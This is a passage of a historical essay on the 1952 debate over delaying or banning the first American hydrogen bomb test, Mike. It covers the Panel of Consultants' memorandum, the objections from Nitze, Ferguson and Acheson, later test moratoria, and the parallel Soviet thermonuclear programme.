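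### Two opinions in Cambridge

The Panel next heard from outside experts at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 19 to 21 June, which Bush and Dulles could not attend. Bundy sent Dulles the minutes and warned him, in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952), that his write-up had sharpened people's positions and that the real state of the discussion was "far from clear". Bundy left out the witnesses' names to protect them.

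A specialist on the Soviet Union spoke first and advised the Panel to design a plan that would work technically and not to worry yet whether Moscow would accept it, since trying to satisfy present Soviet attitudes would only lead to one concession after another. He thought Soviet leaders would bargain seriously about arms only if they came to believe that control served their own interests. Western strength and the facts of modern physics might persuade them of that, but statements of good intentions would not.

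He saw no reason to postpone the development of "new and even larger weapons of mass destruction". He did not believe such weapons would frighten Soviet leaders into starting a war, because war was always a heavy risk for a police state, and he thought it clear that the Soviet Union would develop them in any case. The first point removes one reason for delay, the fear that an American test would provoke an attack. The second challenges Bush's plan more directly, because the plan depended on Soviet restraint. If strength and physics made Moscow bargain, a successful American test might even have made an agreement more likely.

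The opposing view comes at the end of the minutes, in part VII, "Morality". One of the scientific guests said that making new and larger weapons carried a certain stigma. The Americans must seem to countries between the two powers to be deliberately taking the lead in this kind of warfare, he said, and those countries would not accept the excuse that the Soviets would otherwise get there first. He also thought the excuse was wrong, because American success with thermonuclear weapons would greatly stimulate Soviet work that would not necessarily have gone ahead otherwise. He argued that the atomic bomb could help decide a war, but that the hydrogen bomb might be mainly a weapon of horror.

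This was close to Oppenheimer's argument that Soviet work was imitative, but it added a reason why Soviet planners might otherwise leave the weapon alone. That reason is weak, because the American Joint Chiefs had stated their requirement for hydrogen bombs the week before. Professional soldiers evidently did see a military use for them, and Soviet soldiers might well have agreed. The claim that an American success would speed up Soviet work is more plausible, since it could be true even if the Soviet government had already decided to build the bomb. Neither guest offered any evidence about the Soviet programme.

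The Panel spent much more of the three days on atomic weapons in general. Two technical guests thought a few hundred observers could make sure that the Soviet Union undertook no major secret arms effort. The observers would need the right to go anywhere if they showed cause, to inspect declared installations at any time and to question supervisors. Soviet police could still escort them, and they would not need to talk to ordinary citizens. This mattered because the Soviet specialist believed the regime chiefly feared that inspectors would spread foreign ideas. The estimate assumed a much more thorough examination of Soviet industry at the start.

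Such a loose system would probably miss some hidden bombs, and the Panel could accept that. Five years earlier, a dozen undetected atomic bombs would have seemed enough to ruin any agreement. By 1952, according to the minutes, no responsible American military leader thought that two or three atomic bombs could decide a war, so a country would gain less by hiding a few. The minutes do not record the Panel applying this reasoning to hydrogen bombs. But if each hidden bomb could destroy at least twenty times as much ground, a dozen would again matter a great deal, and inspection would have to become much stricter. This is a serious argument for trying to reach agreement before any country had a hydrogen bomb.

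### The September memorandum

The Panel planned to work together from 11 August to 5 September, moving from Princeton to Hanover, New Hampshire, and then back to Cambridge. Bush and Oppenheimer led the work on the test. "The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test" reached the State Department around the start of September and is included in the department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*.

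The Panel's members were nervous about putting anything on paper. A note from Acheson's office, now in the Truman Library (1952), records that Dulles called on Acheson on 2 September and told him that Oppenheimer and Dickey wanted to see him alone. They wondered whether the Panel should report at all, because someone like the Alsops might keep prying until the report was compromised. They also wondered whether it should stop work until the new administration came in. Acheson suggested lunch at his farm that Saturday and said he would not keep any paper there overnight. He also arranged for Nitze, Arneson and Ferguson to tell him that Friday "why a standstill at this juncture would not be good".

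In the memorandum, the Panel argued that a successful American test would drive the Soviet Union to work harder on its own hydrogen bomb, because Soviet leaders would feel an urgent need to match it. The test would also show them that a thermonuclear device was possible, which they could not have learned by spying on the 1946 design. This knowledge would matter most to a government that was still hesitating, because planners who would fund the project only if they thought it had an even chance of success would no longer have a reason to hold back. If Stalin was already committed, as the Soviet specialist believed, the news could at most speed up the work. The Panel also warned that Soviet scientists might learn something about the design from the debris.

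The members also expected the test to be bad propaganda, because the United States would look like the country marching towards nuclear war. Their military argument was more original. The United States and its Western European allies had more targets big enough for a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet Union and its allies did, and the Soviets could get more out of their smaller supply of fissionable material by putting it into hydrogen bombs. DuBridge's 1949 figures had implied that a Super made the best use of scarce material against a target as large as its whole area of damage, so the Soviet Union, with less material and more large targets to aim at, had more to gain from the weapon.

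A world in which both countries had the weapon might therefore be worse for the United States than one in which neither did, even if the Americans got it first. McMahon and the Joint Chiefs had mostly compared an American hydrogen bomb with a Soviet monopoly, and had said little about this possibility. But if hydrogen bombs would do more for the Soviet Union than for the United States, Soviet planners had less reason to give them up, and a Soviet refusal was more likely. Nitze soon raised a related objection.

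The Panel thought the United States could safely wait because it was well ahead in atomic bombs. Strauss had concluded in 1949 that it could not, because the lead was bound to shrink. Oppenheimer and Bush knew it was shrinking. At the May meeting Oppenheimer had said that time was not necessarily on the American side, and Bush had expected the American ability to deliver atomic bombs to the heart of Soviet power to decline faster than the Soviet ability to strike back. On their view, the lead was a reason to try for an agreement soon, while a Soviet violation would still do limited harm.

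They also thought the next President should make the decision. Truman was not running again, and the election was due on 4 November, three days after the test. The winner would have to deal with the consequences of a test he had had no say in.

Above all, the Panel regarded the first test as a point of no return. It believed that a ban or a delay would give people a chance to consider whether they wanted the world to go where it was heading, and that a successful explosion would end that chance. This was not quite true technically. Mike was an 80-ton device and the first usable bombs were perhaps 18 months away, so a ban on all further tests would still have hampered the Americans after Mike. But such a ban would have required the Soviet Union to stop before its first success and the United States only after its own. A ban could treat the two countries alike only while neither had tested,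 and Moscow would probably not have accepted any other kind.

The memorandum was not the Panel's main report, though Acheson's advisers might easily have mistaken it for that. On 11 September, Oppenheimer told Benjamin Cohen, the deputy American representative on the Disarmament Commission, that the Panel did not expect to report until after the new year, according to Cohen's memorandum of their conversation. The main report went to Acheson in January 1953, more than two months after Mike. It described a future in which each side had enough bombs to ruin the other, however many the other had. It also repeated a point from the Cambridge meeting, that statesmen in such a world would have to decide against rash action every time the question arose.

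### A ban, a delay of months and a delay past the election

Three different requests were circulating in Washington by the autumn of 1952, and later accounts often run them together.

| Request | How long it would last | What it needed from Moscow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutual ban | As long as both sides kept it | A promise not to test | To keep either side from getting a hydrogen bomb |
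| A delay of months | Until a new President had taken office and considered the matter | Nothing | To leave him the decision, with time to approach Moscow |
| A delay past the election | About two weeks | Nothing | To keep the test out of the campaign |

Truman could have ordered either delay on his own authority, but a mutual ban required Stalin's agreement. A delay of months made sense as a first step towards a ban, since nobody could have negotiated a ban between early September and 1 November. It could also make sense on its own, because someone who expected Stalin to refuse a ban might still have wanted the next President, rather than Truman, to find out whether he would.

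The two-week delay would have achieved neither aim. The new President would not take office until 20 January 1953, eighty days after the planned test, so a mid-November test would still have presented him with an accomplished fact. Bundy called the suggestion "unrelated" to Bush's. Truman disliked the two-week delay because he thought it let politics affect a matter of national security. That was a fair objection to moving a test for the sake of the campaign, but it did not address Bush's aim of giving the winner a real choice.

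On 23 April 1954, Bush testified for Oppenheimer at the hearing whose transcript Polenberg later edited, and explained why he had gone to Acheson in person. He thought it quite improper to hold the test just before an election and leave the incoming President responsible for the result. He also believed the test would end the chance of the only kind of agreement with Russia he then considered possible, a simple promise not to test. He considered such a promise self-policing because each side would know at once if the other broke it. In 1954 he still thought that going ahead without trying for such an agreement had been a grave mistake.

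Bush was much surer of himself at the hearing than he appears in the minutes of May 1952, where he offers the ban only as an illustration. He may have been cautious in May because he was speaking to officials who had just spent the morning defending a plan built on inspection. His view may also have hardened during the summer, or after the Soviet test of August 1953. Bundy remembered him as already "deeply seized" with the danger in early 1952, though Bundy was writing three decades later. By the time Bush saw Acheson, he was arguing for the ban. He respected the rules of secrecy and made his case only in private, and he never put it to Truman.

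## Why the test went ahead on schedule, and what limits came later

In 1949 the bomb's supporters had mostly argued against giving it up. Bush and the Panel wanted only to stop or delay testing, and this time State Department officials responded to the actual proposal.

### Ferguson and the demand for inspection

John Ferguson, Nitze's deputy on the Policy Planning Staff, objected as soon as Bush described his idea on 6 May. The United States was arguing at the United Nations that countries had to disclose their forces and let others verify the figures before anyone disarmed. According to the State Department minutes, Ferguson thought a ban without inspection would remove the "flavor and core" of that argument and lead many people to believe that inspection was not essential.

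He had reason to worry, because Gromyko had wanted to ban atomic weapons first and work out enforcement later. Soviet diplomats could have cited an American exception for hydrogen bombs whenever American delegates asked for inspectors. Officials at the meeting already felt a similar constraint on germ warfare, which Communist governments were accusing the United States of using. Bush complained that, to protect its position on atomic energy, the country could discuss controls on biological weapons only in terms of disclosure and verification, even though it did not know enough about whether such verification would work. The others agreed that the two positions had to match.

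The Americans wanted inspectors because they usually had no other way to check a promise, but they could check a test ban with aircraft. They could therefore have defended the ban as consistent with their rule against unverifiable promises, though doing so in public would have required them to explain how they detected tests, which Truman had declined to do in 1949. Official policy was also looser than Ferguson implied. Hickerson had told the meeting that Truman and Acheson wanted governments to discuss verification first, but had said publicly that other disarmament work need not wait until everyone approved a verification system. The ban would have made the American position somewhat less consistent, in talks that American officials expected to make no progress while the Korean War lasted.

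### Nitze on cheating, monitoring and strength

Nitze gave Acheson the main argument against the Panel's plan. He argued that if a test ban favored the United States, the Soviet Union would use it to catch up and then break it with a test of its own.

This argument was stronger than it would have been in 1949, because the United States now had a lead to lose. Under a ban, the Americans would have stopped just short of their first test while Soviet scientists kept working towards theirs. But a Soviet violation would have done limited damage. With Mike almost ready to fire, the United States could have answered a Soviet test about as soon as it could get a task force back to the Pacific. It would have given up the lead it stood to gain by testing in 1952, but would not have fallen years behind.

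Nitze's reasoning would also rule out limits on any weapon, because it assumes that Moscow breaks every agreement that favours the United States and Washington refuses every agreement that favours the Soviet Union. The two countries can limit a weapon only if both would be better off without it, so Nitze needed to show that this was not true of the hydrogen bomb. The Panel had helped him by arguing that the bomb would do more for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

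He also doubted that the United States would always be able to monitor a ban from outside. If it lost that ability it would need inspectors, and he thought Moscow would never accept them. He was right to worry about small explosions and underground ones, which release little or no debris into the air. Bundy accepted in 1982 that a ban on all tests would require inspection on the ground. But Mike, the hydrogen test that officials were discussing in 1952, had an expected yield of about five megatons, and the means of detecting large explosions improved. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, sent to President Kennedy's disarmament adviser in March 1961, gives the United States a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting underwater explosions of 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union and China, less than a ten-thousandth of Mike's expected yield. Fisk added that for twelve years other intelligence sources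 had helped to alert the detection system to where and when the Soviets were preparing to test.

The Americans used their own explosions to practice collecting debris. In *Advance Notification to the United Kingdom and Canada of United States Atomic Tests*, a memorandum for the file, Arneson (1952) recorded telling British and Canadian officials on 24 October that two tests would begin early the next month. They would later receive the exact time and the weather conditions so that their aircraft could intercept the clouds. He did not hint at what the devices were, and they did not ask. Mike therefore gave Western analysts debris from a full-scale hydrogen explosion to compare with later samples. They would not have had that debris if a ban had come first.

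Nitze's last argument was that a hydrogen bomb, added to the existing lead in atomic bombs, might intimidate the Soviet Union into accepting disarmament. His own evidence was mixed. In May he had told the Panel that Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, had advised East European delegates in September 1950 not to worry about the American build-up, because the United States could not sustain it for long. More recently the Russians had reportedly told the Chinese that American arms production was lagging badly. Nitze warned that the Russians might have said these things only for effect. If they meant them, nearly two years of rearmament had not frightened them much. A supporter of the bomb could reply that they needed a more striking demonstration.

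The hope of intimidating Moscow also conflicts with the warning that it would cheat. A government that would break any agreement favouring the United States would presumably break one it had signed under pressure, unless American strength also deterred it from cheating. The United States did test first, but the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later and signed no arms agreement for a decade.

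The officials at the May meeting also had a fear that even perfect Soviet compliance would not have removed. They agreed that the last thing the United States wanted was a one-sided "standstill" in rearmament. Nitze was concerned that Moscow might take a concrete step to reduce tension and so persuade the West to let down its guard. A ban on hydrogen tests could have been such a step. This worry was reasonable for a government trying to build up armies in Europe, but it is also an argument against almost any successful agreement with a rival.

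### Acheson, Lovett and a proposal Truman never saw

Acheson had once been more open to a pause than any of these men. In November 1949 he had suggested stopping work for up to two years, without Soviet agreement if necessary. The United States would have given up little by pausing then, when neither country knew how to build the weapon, but a pause in September 1952 would have meant holding back a device that was nearly ready.

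When he called in his advisers before seeing Oppenheimer and Dickey, he asked them why a standstill would not be good, rather than whether it would be. According to the note in the Truman Library, he also wanted advice on whether the department should receive the Panel's report orally instead of in writing. An oral report would have been harder to leak, but it would have left Truman and his successor with no text to read.

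Durward Sandifer, the deputy assistant secretary for United Nations affairs, advised caution on that point. He wrote that the department would not want to appear to be suppressing anything the Panel reported, but he saw no necessary connection between the election and the Panel's work. Like Ferguson, he also wanted to protect an advantage in the debate over disarmament. He thought the United States had won an unusually favourable position against the Soviet Union at the United Nations, and he wanted any step that might affect it to be examined with the greatest care first.

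Bundy, writing in The New York Review of Books, gave a simpler reason for Acheson's refusal. Acheson believed that technical success and political support had given the test a momentum nobody could stop, and Bundy thought he was almost surely right. There was also pressure to go faster. Earlier in 1952 the acting Secretary of Defense, Foster, had argued in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that recent developments were significant enough for the government to re-evaluate its whole effort. To postpone the test, Acheson would have had to fight the Pentagon, the AEC and Congress in the last months of an administration. Still, he was one of the few people who could have tried, and the belief that nobody could stop the test helped keep it on schedule.

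In October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, quickly dismissed the Panel's suggestions at a meeting of the National Security Council. The Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) refers to a 9 October session of the Council's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which was probably this meeting. The committee consisted of Acheson, Lovett and Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the AEC. A month earlier Lay, the Council's executive secretary, had circulated a statement, approved by Truman, that the President wanted the committee's advice before any major decision on producing, deploying or using atomic weapons. Ideas about the bomb that the committee rejected had no other regular way of reaching him.

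Lovett even suggested destroying the papers on the proposal. His reason is uncertain, but he was anxious about secrecy in general. In another National Security Council memorandum, dated 12 November, he opposed any announcement of the test because it might hamper the investigation and punishment of security breaches. The Panel's members had also feared a leak. Their memorandum survived, and the State Department eventually published it.

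Truman never saw the request for a ban or a long delay. He would very probably have refused, since he would not order even a two-week postponement. But most of Ferguson and Nitze's objections applied to a ban, not to a delay alone. A delay until the spring of 1953 required no promise from Moscow, so there would have been no agreement to verify or break. It would have given Soviet scientists a few months to catch up, and the new President might have found it awkward to start again. Those drawbacks were modest, and Acheson and Lovett could have presented them to Truman separately from the ban.

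### The election date

Hans Bethe, who was back at Los Alamos by 1952, wanted a much shorter delay. He had once told Dean that he could not in good conscience work on the hydrogen bomb, but he came to see it as inevitable once it looked workable. On 9 September he wrote to Dean again to ask for a later test. Wellerstein (2012) published the letter in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* and noted that it contains no argument about the arms race.

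The test was due three days before the election, and Bethe feared that members of Congress or newspaper columnists would use a success as campaign material. The public might conclude that the country was now invincible and could risk a major war, and the best arguments against that idea were classified. He was more worried about Western Europe, where he expected news of the bomb to cause fear rather than confidence and to strengthen neutralism. He did not trust secrecy to prevent this, because people on the island of Kwajalein might see the explosion, and fallout or shock waves might reveal it.

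He wanted to wait at least until 5 November, and preferably until the 15th. He also suggested that Oppenheimer brief the two candidates, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. He wrote that a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the laboratory's programme, with only slightly more risk of bad weather. His estimate shows that 1 November was not a technical deadline, though it does not cover the longer delay that the Panel wanted. Planners had already moved the test back from 1 October.

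Truman would not order a delay for political reasons, but he let it be known that he would not mind if somebody found a technical reason to wait until after the election. The AEC sent one of its commissioners, Eugene Zuckert, to Enewetak to look for one. The weather favoured going ahead as planned, so Zuckert found no reason to wait and the date stood. Truman's distinction is hard to follow, because a delay sought for the sake of the election would still have been political if Zuckert had blamed the weather.

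The presidential campaign ended without the scandal Bethe had feared. According to Wellerstein, reporters knew of the explosion within hours, but no newspaper story appeared until 7 November, three days after Eisenhower won. Wellerstein attributes this to restraint by the press. It was also luck, since the government could not make the thousands of men who saw the explosion keep quiet.

### Murray's offer after the test

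Another AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, wanted to approach Moscow after the test instead of before it. In September he sent Dean a draft memorandum for the National Security Council. Murray (1952) argued that any announcement of a successful shot should renew America's assurances of peaceful intent, and that it would be a "unique opportunity" to offer the Soviet Union new talks on international control. He thought the offer would at least blunt Soviet propaganda about the bomb and might restart the stalled negotiations.

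Murray's timing had advantages over Bush's. It required no delay, so the Pentagon and Congress had little to object to, and the United States would have negotiated with proof that its design worked. Nitze, who hoped that strength would bring Moscow to terms, could have supported it. McMahon had suggested much the same order of events in 1949.

But after a successful test the two sides could no longer have made the same promise. The Soviet Union would have had to either accept permanent inferiority or demand that the Americans give up a weapon they already knew how to make. Moscow was unlikely to accept inferiority, and holding the Americans to such a promise would have required the intrusive inspection that Moscow had rejected since 1946. Murray's offer was therefore much less likely to succeed than Bush's, although it was much easier to make. The government never made the offer, and that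 November its senior officials were still arguing over whether to announce the test.

### Mike

The United States fired Mike at Enewetak on 1 November 1952, when it was still 31 October in Washington. The explosion released 10.4 megatons, about twice the expected yield and roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. This was within the range that the commissioners had given Truman in 1949.

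Dean reported that the island of Elugelab, where the device had stood, was missing. An underwater crater some 1,500 yards across had taken its place. The task force had evacuated the atoll as a precaution and found no significant fallout there. One pilot died when his aircraft went down in the lagoon during the flights to sample the cloud. Truman had Dean send the news at once to Eisenhower, who had just won the election.

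### The hydrogen bomb in the Oppenheimer case

Oppenheimer, who had chaired both the General Advisory Committee and the Panel, soon had his opposition to the bomb used against him. In late 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his brief for the Super, accused Oppenheimer of being "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The formal charges that followed included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and people who already doubted his loyalty also held his attempt to postpone Mike against him. Bush and Conant both protested that policy advice was being used as evidence.

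Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, agreed that the charge was irrelevant. Yet he wrote in the majority opinion that anyone advising on such matters had to be convinced that the country needed the "strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy observed that Eisenhower would not have met that standard. Anyone who had recommended a ban on hydrogen tests would also have fallen short of it. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in June 1954, and later advisers had reason to hesitate to propose restraint, even in secret.

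### Then or never

Bundy wrote of Fermi and Rabi's proposal that "it was then or never", because a ban had to come before the first hydrogen bomb. He thought Bush understood this but acted too late.

Yet when Bush raised his idea at the State Department, the first test was six months away, and a ban could still have stopped it. His proposal was too late only in that Los Alamos now had a promising design, the military wanted the weapon and the organisers had a date. If Bundy is right about 1952, the time for proposing a ban ran out well before the test, and the best opportunity came when hardly anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

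Governments did discuss and accept limits on testing after Mike:

| Limit | Outcome | What it stopped | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium considered in 1954 | The United States decided against it | Nothing | All testing |
| Pause by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Lasted from November 1958 to September 1961 | Nuclear tests by all three | Existing bombs, production, design work and preparations for new tests |
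| Treaty of 1963 | Still in force | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Existing bombs, production and underground tests |

The idea of a test moratorium came up in 1954, after fallout from the Bravo test caused alarm abroad. Eisenhower liked the idea and told the National Security Council that it could put the Russians on the spot. The National Security Archive describes a divided administration, in which Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw that a halt would improve America's image, while Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, and senior Pentagon officials wanted more tests to keep the American lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) examined the idea against existing policy on the balanced reduction of all armaments. The National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future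 Tests of Nuclear Weapons* lists, among other reports, one from the Defense Department opposing a halt.

Dulles soon had doubts too. On 25 May Merchant (1954), a senior State Department official, noted that Dulles now feared a moratorium might handicap American missile work and dampen the scientists' spirit of enterprise. A month later the Council decided not to agree to one for the time being. That October a British diplomat suggested that the West could propose a moratorium to Moscow for its propaganda value, with no risk that Moscow would accept. Dulles turned that down as well. In February 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw nothing to gain from banning thermonuclear tests outside a proper disarmament agreement, a view close to what Ferguson had told Bush.

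This episode supports Bundy. In 1952 the United States wanted a test to learn whether a hydrogen bomb would work. By 1954 it knew that one would, but that success had given it new reasons to keep testing, because it now had missiles to arm and laboratories to keep busy.

By 1958 the balance of opinion had shifted, but an Ad Hoc Working Group of government scientists and officials could not agree whether stopping tests would be a net military advantage or disadvantage to the United States. It expected the effect on the laboratories to depend on how long the halt lasted and whether their staff thought it permanent. It also expected Soviet weapons to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that November without a treaty or inspectors.

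The pause provides some evidence for Nitze's fear of cheating. In June 1961 the Department of State's *Nusup 1257 to Geneva* included a warning that Moscow wanted to prolong the "uncontrolled moratorium" because the United States would find it increasingly hard to resume testing. On 1 September the Soviet Union itself resumed, with a long series that it had prepared in secret during the pause and that included an explosion of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. This did not break a treaty, and Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to test again. A ban in 1952 would have carried the same risk of secret preparation. The danger would have been smaller in one respect, because a country breaking the ban would have been testing its first hydrogen device rather than improving an arsenal.

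The 1963 treaty lasted because its limits were narrower. Each side could check compliance largely from outside the other's territory, as Bush had wanted, and could continue designing weapons and testing them underground. The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, along with most of their fallout and any further explosions on the scale of those in 1961, but it did not take any hydrogen bombs out of service. So Bundy was right that nobody could recover the chance to keep the weapon from existing, although "never" is too strong for limits on testing in general. Those limits became easier to agree on once both countries had the bomb and could give up a kind of test they no longer needed.

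## Whether the Soviet Union would have accepted and kept a ban

In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, Bundy found no evidence that Stalin had hesitated over the hydrogen bomb. He supposed that Moscow had decided in the same months as Truman, and quite possibly earlier. According to documents now available from Russian archives, the decision came a few weeks after Truman's. But by then Soviet theorists had been studying the weapon for years, largely because their government knew that the Americans were studying it.

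### Soviet work before Truman's announcement

In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, that the heat of an atomic bomb could turn hydrogen into helium and release still more energy. Kurchatov already had intelligence reports of American work on the same idea, according to *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* by German Goncharov, a weapons physicist who later helped design the first Soviet two-stage bomb. That November the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about an American superbomb. Bohr replied that he thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer did not convince Soviet officials, but it strengthened their belief that the atomic bomb should come first. A small group under Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical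 work on fusion in June 1946.

On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact in London a detailed description of the Super as Los Alamos had understood it two years earlier. Stalin had a Russian translation within six weeks. On 10 June the Soviet government ordered its scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible. It also set up a second group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, to check Zel'dovich's calculations.

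That autumn Sakharov proposed a different design, which alternated layers of uranium and deuterium so that neutrons from fusion would split the uranium. His colleagues called it the Sloika, or Layer Cake. Vitaly Ginzburg, another member of the group, suggested replacing the deuterium with a solid fuel, lithium-6 deuteride. Neither man had access to Fuchs's papers. Oppenheimer's description of Soviet atomic work as imitative was therefore only partly true of the hydrogen bomb, because the government had started its studies in response to American ones but its scientists soon developed their own ideas.

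In June 1949 a conference at Sarov, the Soviet weapons laboratory, recommended further work on both Sakharov's design and the Soviet version of the Super. Beria did not act on the recommendations. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Beria was preoccupied with the coming atomic test. That explains the delay over the summer, but the test succeeded in August and Beria made no decision for another five months. The laboratory merely added some theorists to its hydrogen bomb group in December.

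Within four days of Truman announcing the American programme, Beria's committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb. Beria sent Stalin draft decrees, which Stalin signed at once. Beria's accompanying letter said that the weapon would be very difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1946 | Zel'dovich's group begins theoretical work |
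| March 1948 | Fuchs hands over his description of the Super |
| June 1948 | The Soviet government orders feasibility studies |
| Autumn 1948 | Sakharov conceives the layered design |
| June 1949 | The Sarov conference recommends further work |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| **31 January 1950** | **Truman announces the American programme** |
| 26 February 1950 | The Soviet government orders its scientists to develop a hydrogen bomb |
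| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests Mike (10.4 megatons) |
| 12 August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests the layered bomb (about 400 kilotons) |
| 1 March 1954 | The United States tests Bravo (15 megatons) |
| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a two-stage bomb (1.6 megatons) |

Beria's letter is better evidence for Oppenheimer's case than anything Oppenheimer had in 1949, because Beria's stated reason for building the bomb was that the Americans were building it. But Beria already had a design, a research plan and two groups of theorists, and he might well have asked for the same decree later in 1950 if Truman had said nothing. The documents show what prompted the decision in February, but not how long Stalin would otherwise have waited. The Soviet feasibility studies of 1948 had also followed from secret American theoretical work, which Bundy's test ban would have allowed to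 continue.

### Mike, Bravo and the fallout

The February decree called for a one-megaton layered bomb weighing no more than five tons. The scientists were to explode a trial model in June 1952 and finish the full bomb in 1954. According to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, they could not meet the June date, and in December 1951 the government moved the trial to March 1953.

The Panel of Consultants had predicted that an American success would make the Soviet Union work harder. On 2 December 1952, a month after Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans appeared to have tested a device of this type, and that everyone at Sarov must make every effort to finish the layered bomb. This urgency does not seem to have saved any time, since the scientists exploded the bomb five months later than the government had planned before Mike.

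The Panel had also expected Mike to prove to Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible. It apparently did not, because they did not know what the Americans had exploded. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation about a memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's successor as premier, in which officials said only that they thought the American test had been at least partly thermonuclear, without giving its yield.

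The Panel had feared that an American success would help Soviet scientists, and Bravo did help them, sixteen months after Mike. Since 1952 they had been looking for a two-stage design, in which one atomic bomb would compress a separate thermonuclear charge, but they did not know how to make it work. In January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov were still proposing to compress the charge with the pressure of hot gas. Goncharov writes that Bravo convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had found an effective method. This could not be either of the designs that the Soviet programme had started with, so it had to be a two-stage design. In March and April they realised that radiation from the atomic bomb could do the compressing, as it did in the American design. The Panel had been thinking of Mike rather than Bravo, but a ban that stopped Mike would have stopped Bravo as well.

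Soviet scientists very probably learned nothing from Mike's fallout, though York and the Panel had both raised the possibility that they would. They were unsure whether the explosion had been thermonuclear, so they can hardly have worked out how the device's parts were arranged. By 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris over China and the Soviet Union, and analysts could tell that Bravo was thermonuclear, but Holloway found that they did not get the design from the debris. In November 1955 Kurchatov and others wrote to the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. They guessed from the size of the explosions that the Americans had, which they would not have needed to do if they had copied the principle from the debris.

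Other theories attribute the Soviet two-stage design to espionage. Fuchs's 1948 papers contained an early form of compression by radiation, but the Soviet designers never analysed it and preferred a simpler arrangement. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, find nothing in the declassified papers to suggest that a later spy supplied the idea. They add that if one had, the security services would probably have claimed the credit by now, if only to discredit Sakharov, who became a dissident. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the origin of the design as unsolved, with only circumstantial evidence for any answer. An unknown spy or a half-remembered hint from Fuchs remains possible, but Mike's fallout is one of the less likely sources.

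### Would Moscow have signed?

Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* gives good reasons to expect that Stalin would have refused. It describes a policy that Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". He thought the Americans would use the atomic bomb to pressure him, and that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. So the bomb made him more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. He would have been suspicious if a country with far more atomic bombs had proposed that both sides forgo the next weapon.

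Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's hope that the atomic bomb could bring the two sides together. He gave up that view and came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him in 1945. The situation in 1949 differed in one important way because neither country yet had a hydrogen bomb, so a ban would not have required Stalin to accept an American monopoly.

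Sakharov was harsher, writing in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or foolishness, and exploited it. Sakharov worked on the programme, but in 1949 he was a young theorist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was writing more than thirty years later. His certainty is hard to reconcile with Beria's months of inaction. He was also describing the reaction to an American decision to stop work, which would be easier to mistake for foolishness than an agreement under which both sides kept their laboratories running. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* recounts that he remained convinced all his life that his weapons work had been necessary. He would have found that harder to believe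 if he had thought an American offer could have stopped both programmes.

Stalin would also have heard little argument in favour of a ban. Holloway found no moral opposition among Soviet scientists comparable to the General Advisory Committee's before the test of November 1955. At that test, Sakharov saw blinded birds writhing on the ground near the explosion site, and Kurchatov returned saying that nobody could ever use such weapons.

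The timing was also bad for negotiating a ban. On 30 January 1950, the day before Truman's announcement, Stalin sent word to the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that he was now willing to help him attack the South. Talks on a ban that began that winter would probably still have been going on when the Korean War started in June.

All of this is inference, because no American ever asked Moscow whether it would accept a ban. The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan does not show that Moscow would have refused a test ban, which needed no inspectors and was closer to Gromyko's own proposal of 1946. Stalin would also have given up little by signing. He had no hydrogen device to test before 1953, his theorists could have kept working, and he could have put off some of the expense that Beria warned him about. I would therefore not rule out that even Stalin would have signed, but his signature would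 have been weak evidence that he meant to give up the hydrogen bomb.

An agreement without inspectors might have left Moscow unable to detect an American breach promptly, a drawback that Bush overlooked. According to Bundy's minutes of the Cambridge meeting, two technical guests predicted that the Soviet Union would demand more thorough verification than the United States because it would be more afraid of gaps in an agreement. The Soviet confusion over Mike shows that in 1952 only the Americans could count on detecting a breach immediately. Soviet officials might have had to rely on American newspapers, which reported the explosion within a week but would have been an unusual way to verify a treaty.

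The Soviet specialist at the same meeting expected Moscow to build the bomb in any case, but still thought it quite possible that private talks between Stalin and Kennan, by then the ambassador in Moscow, would produce something constructive. Washington would have given up very little by holding such talks, and would have learned something about Stalin's intentions even from a flat refusal.

### The new leaders of 1953

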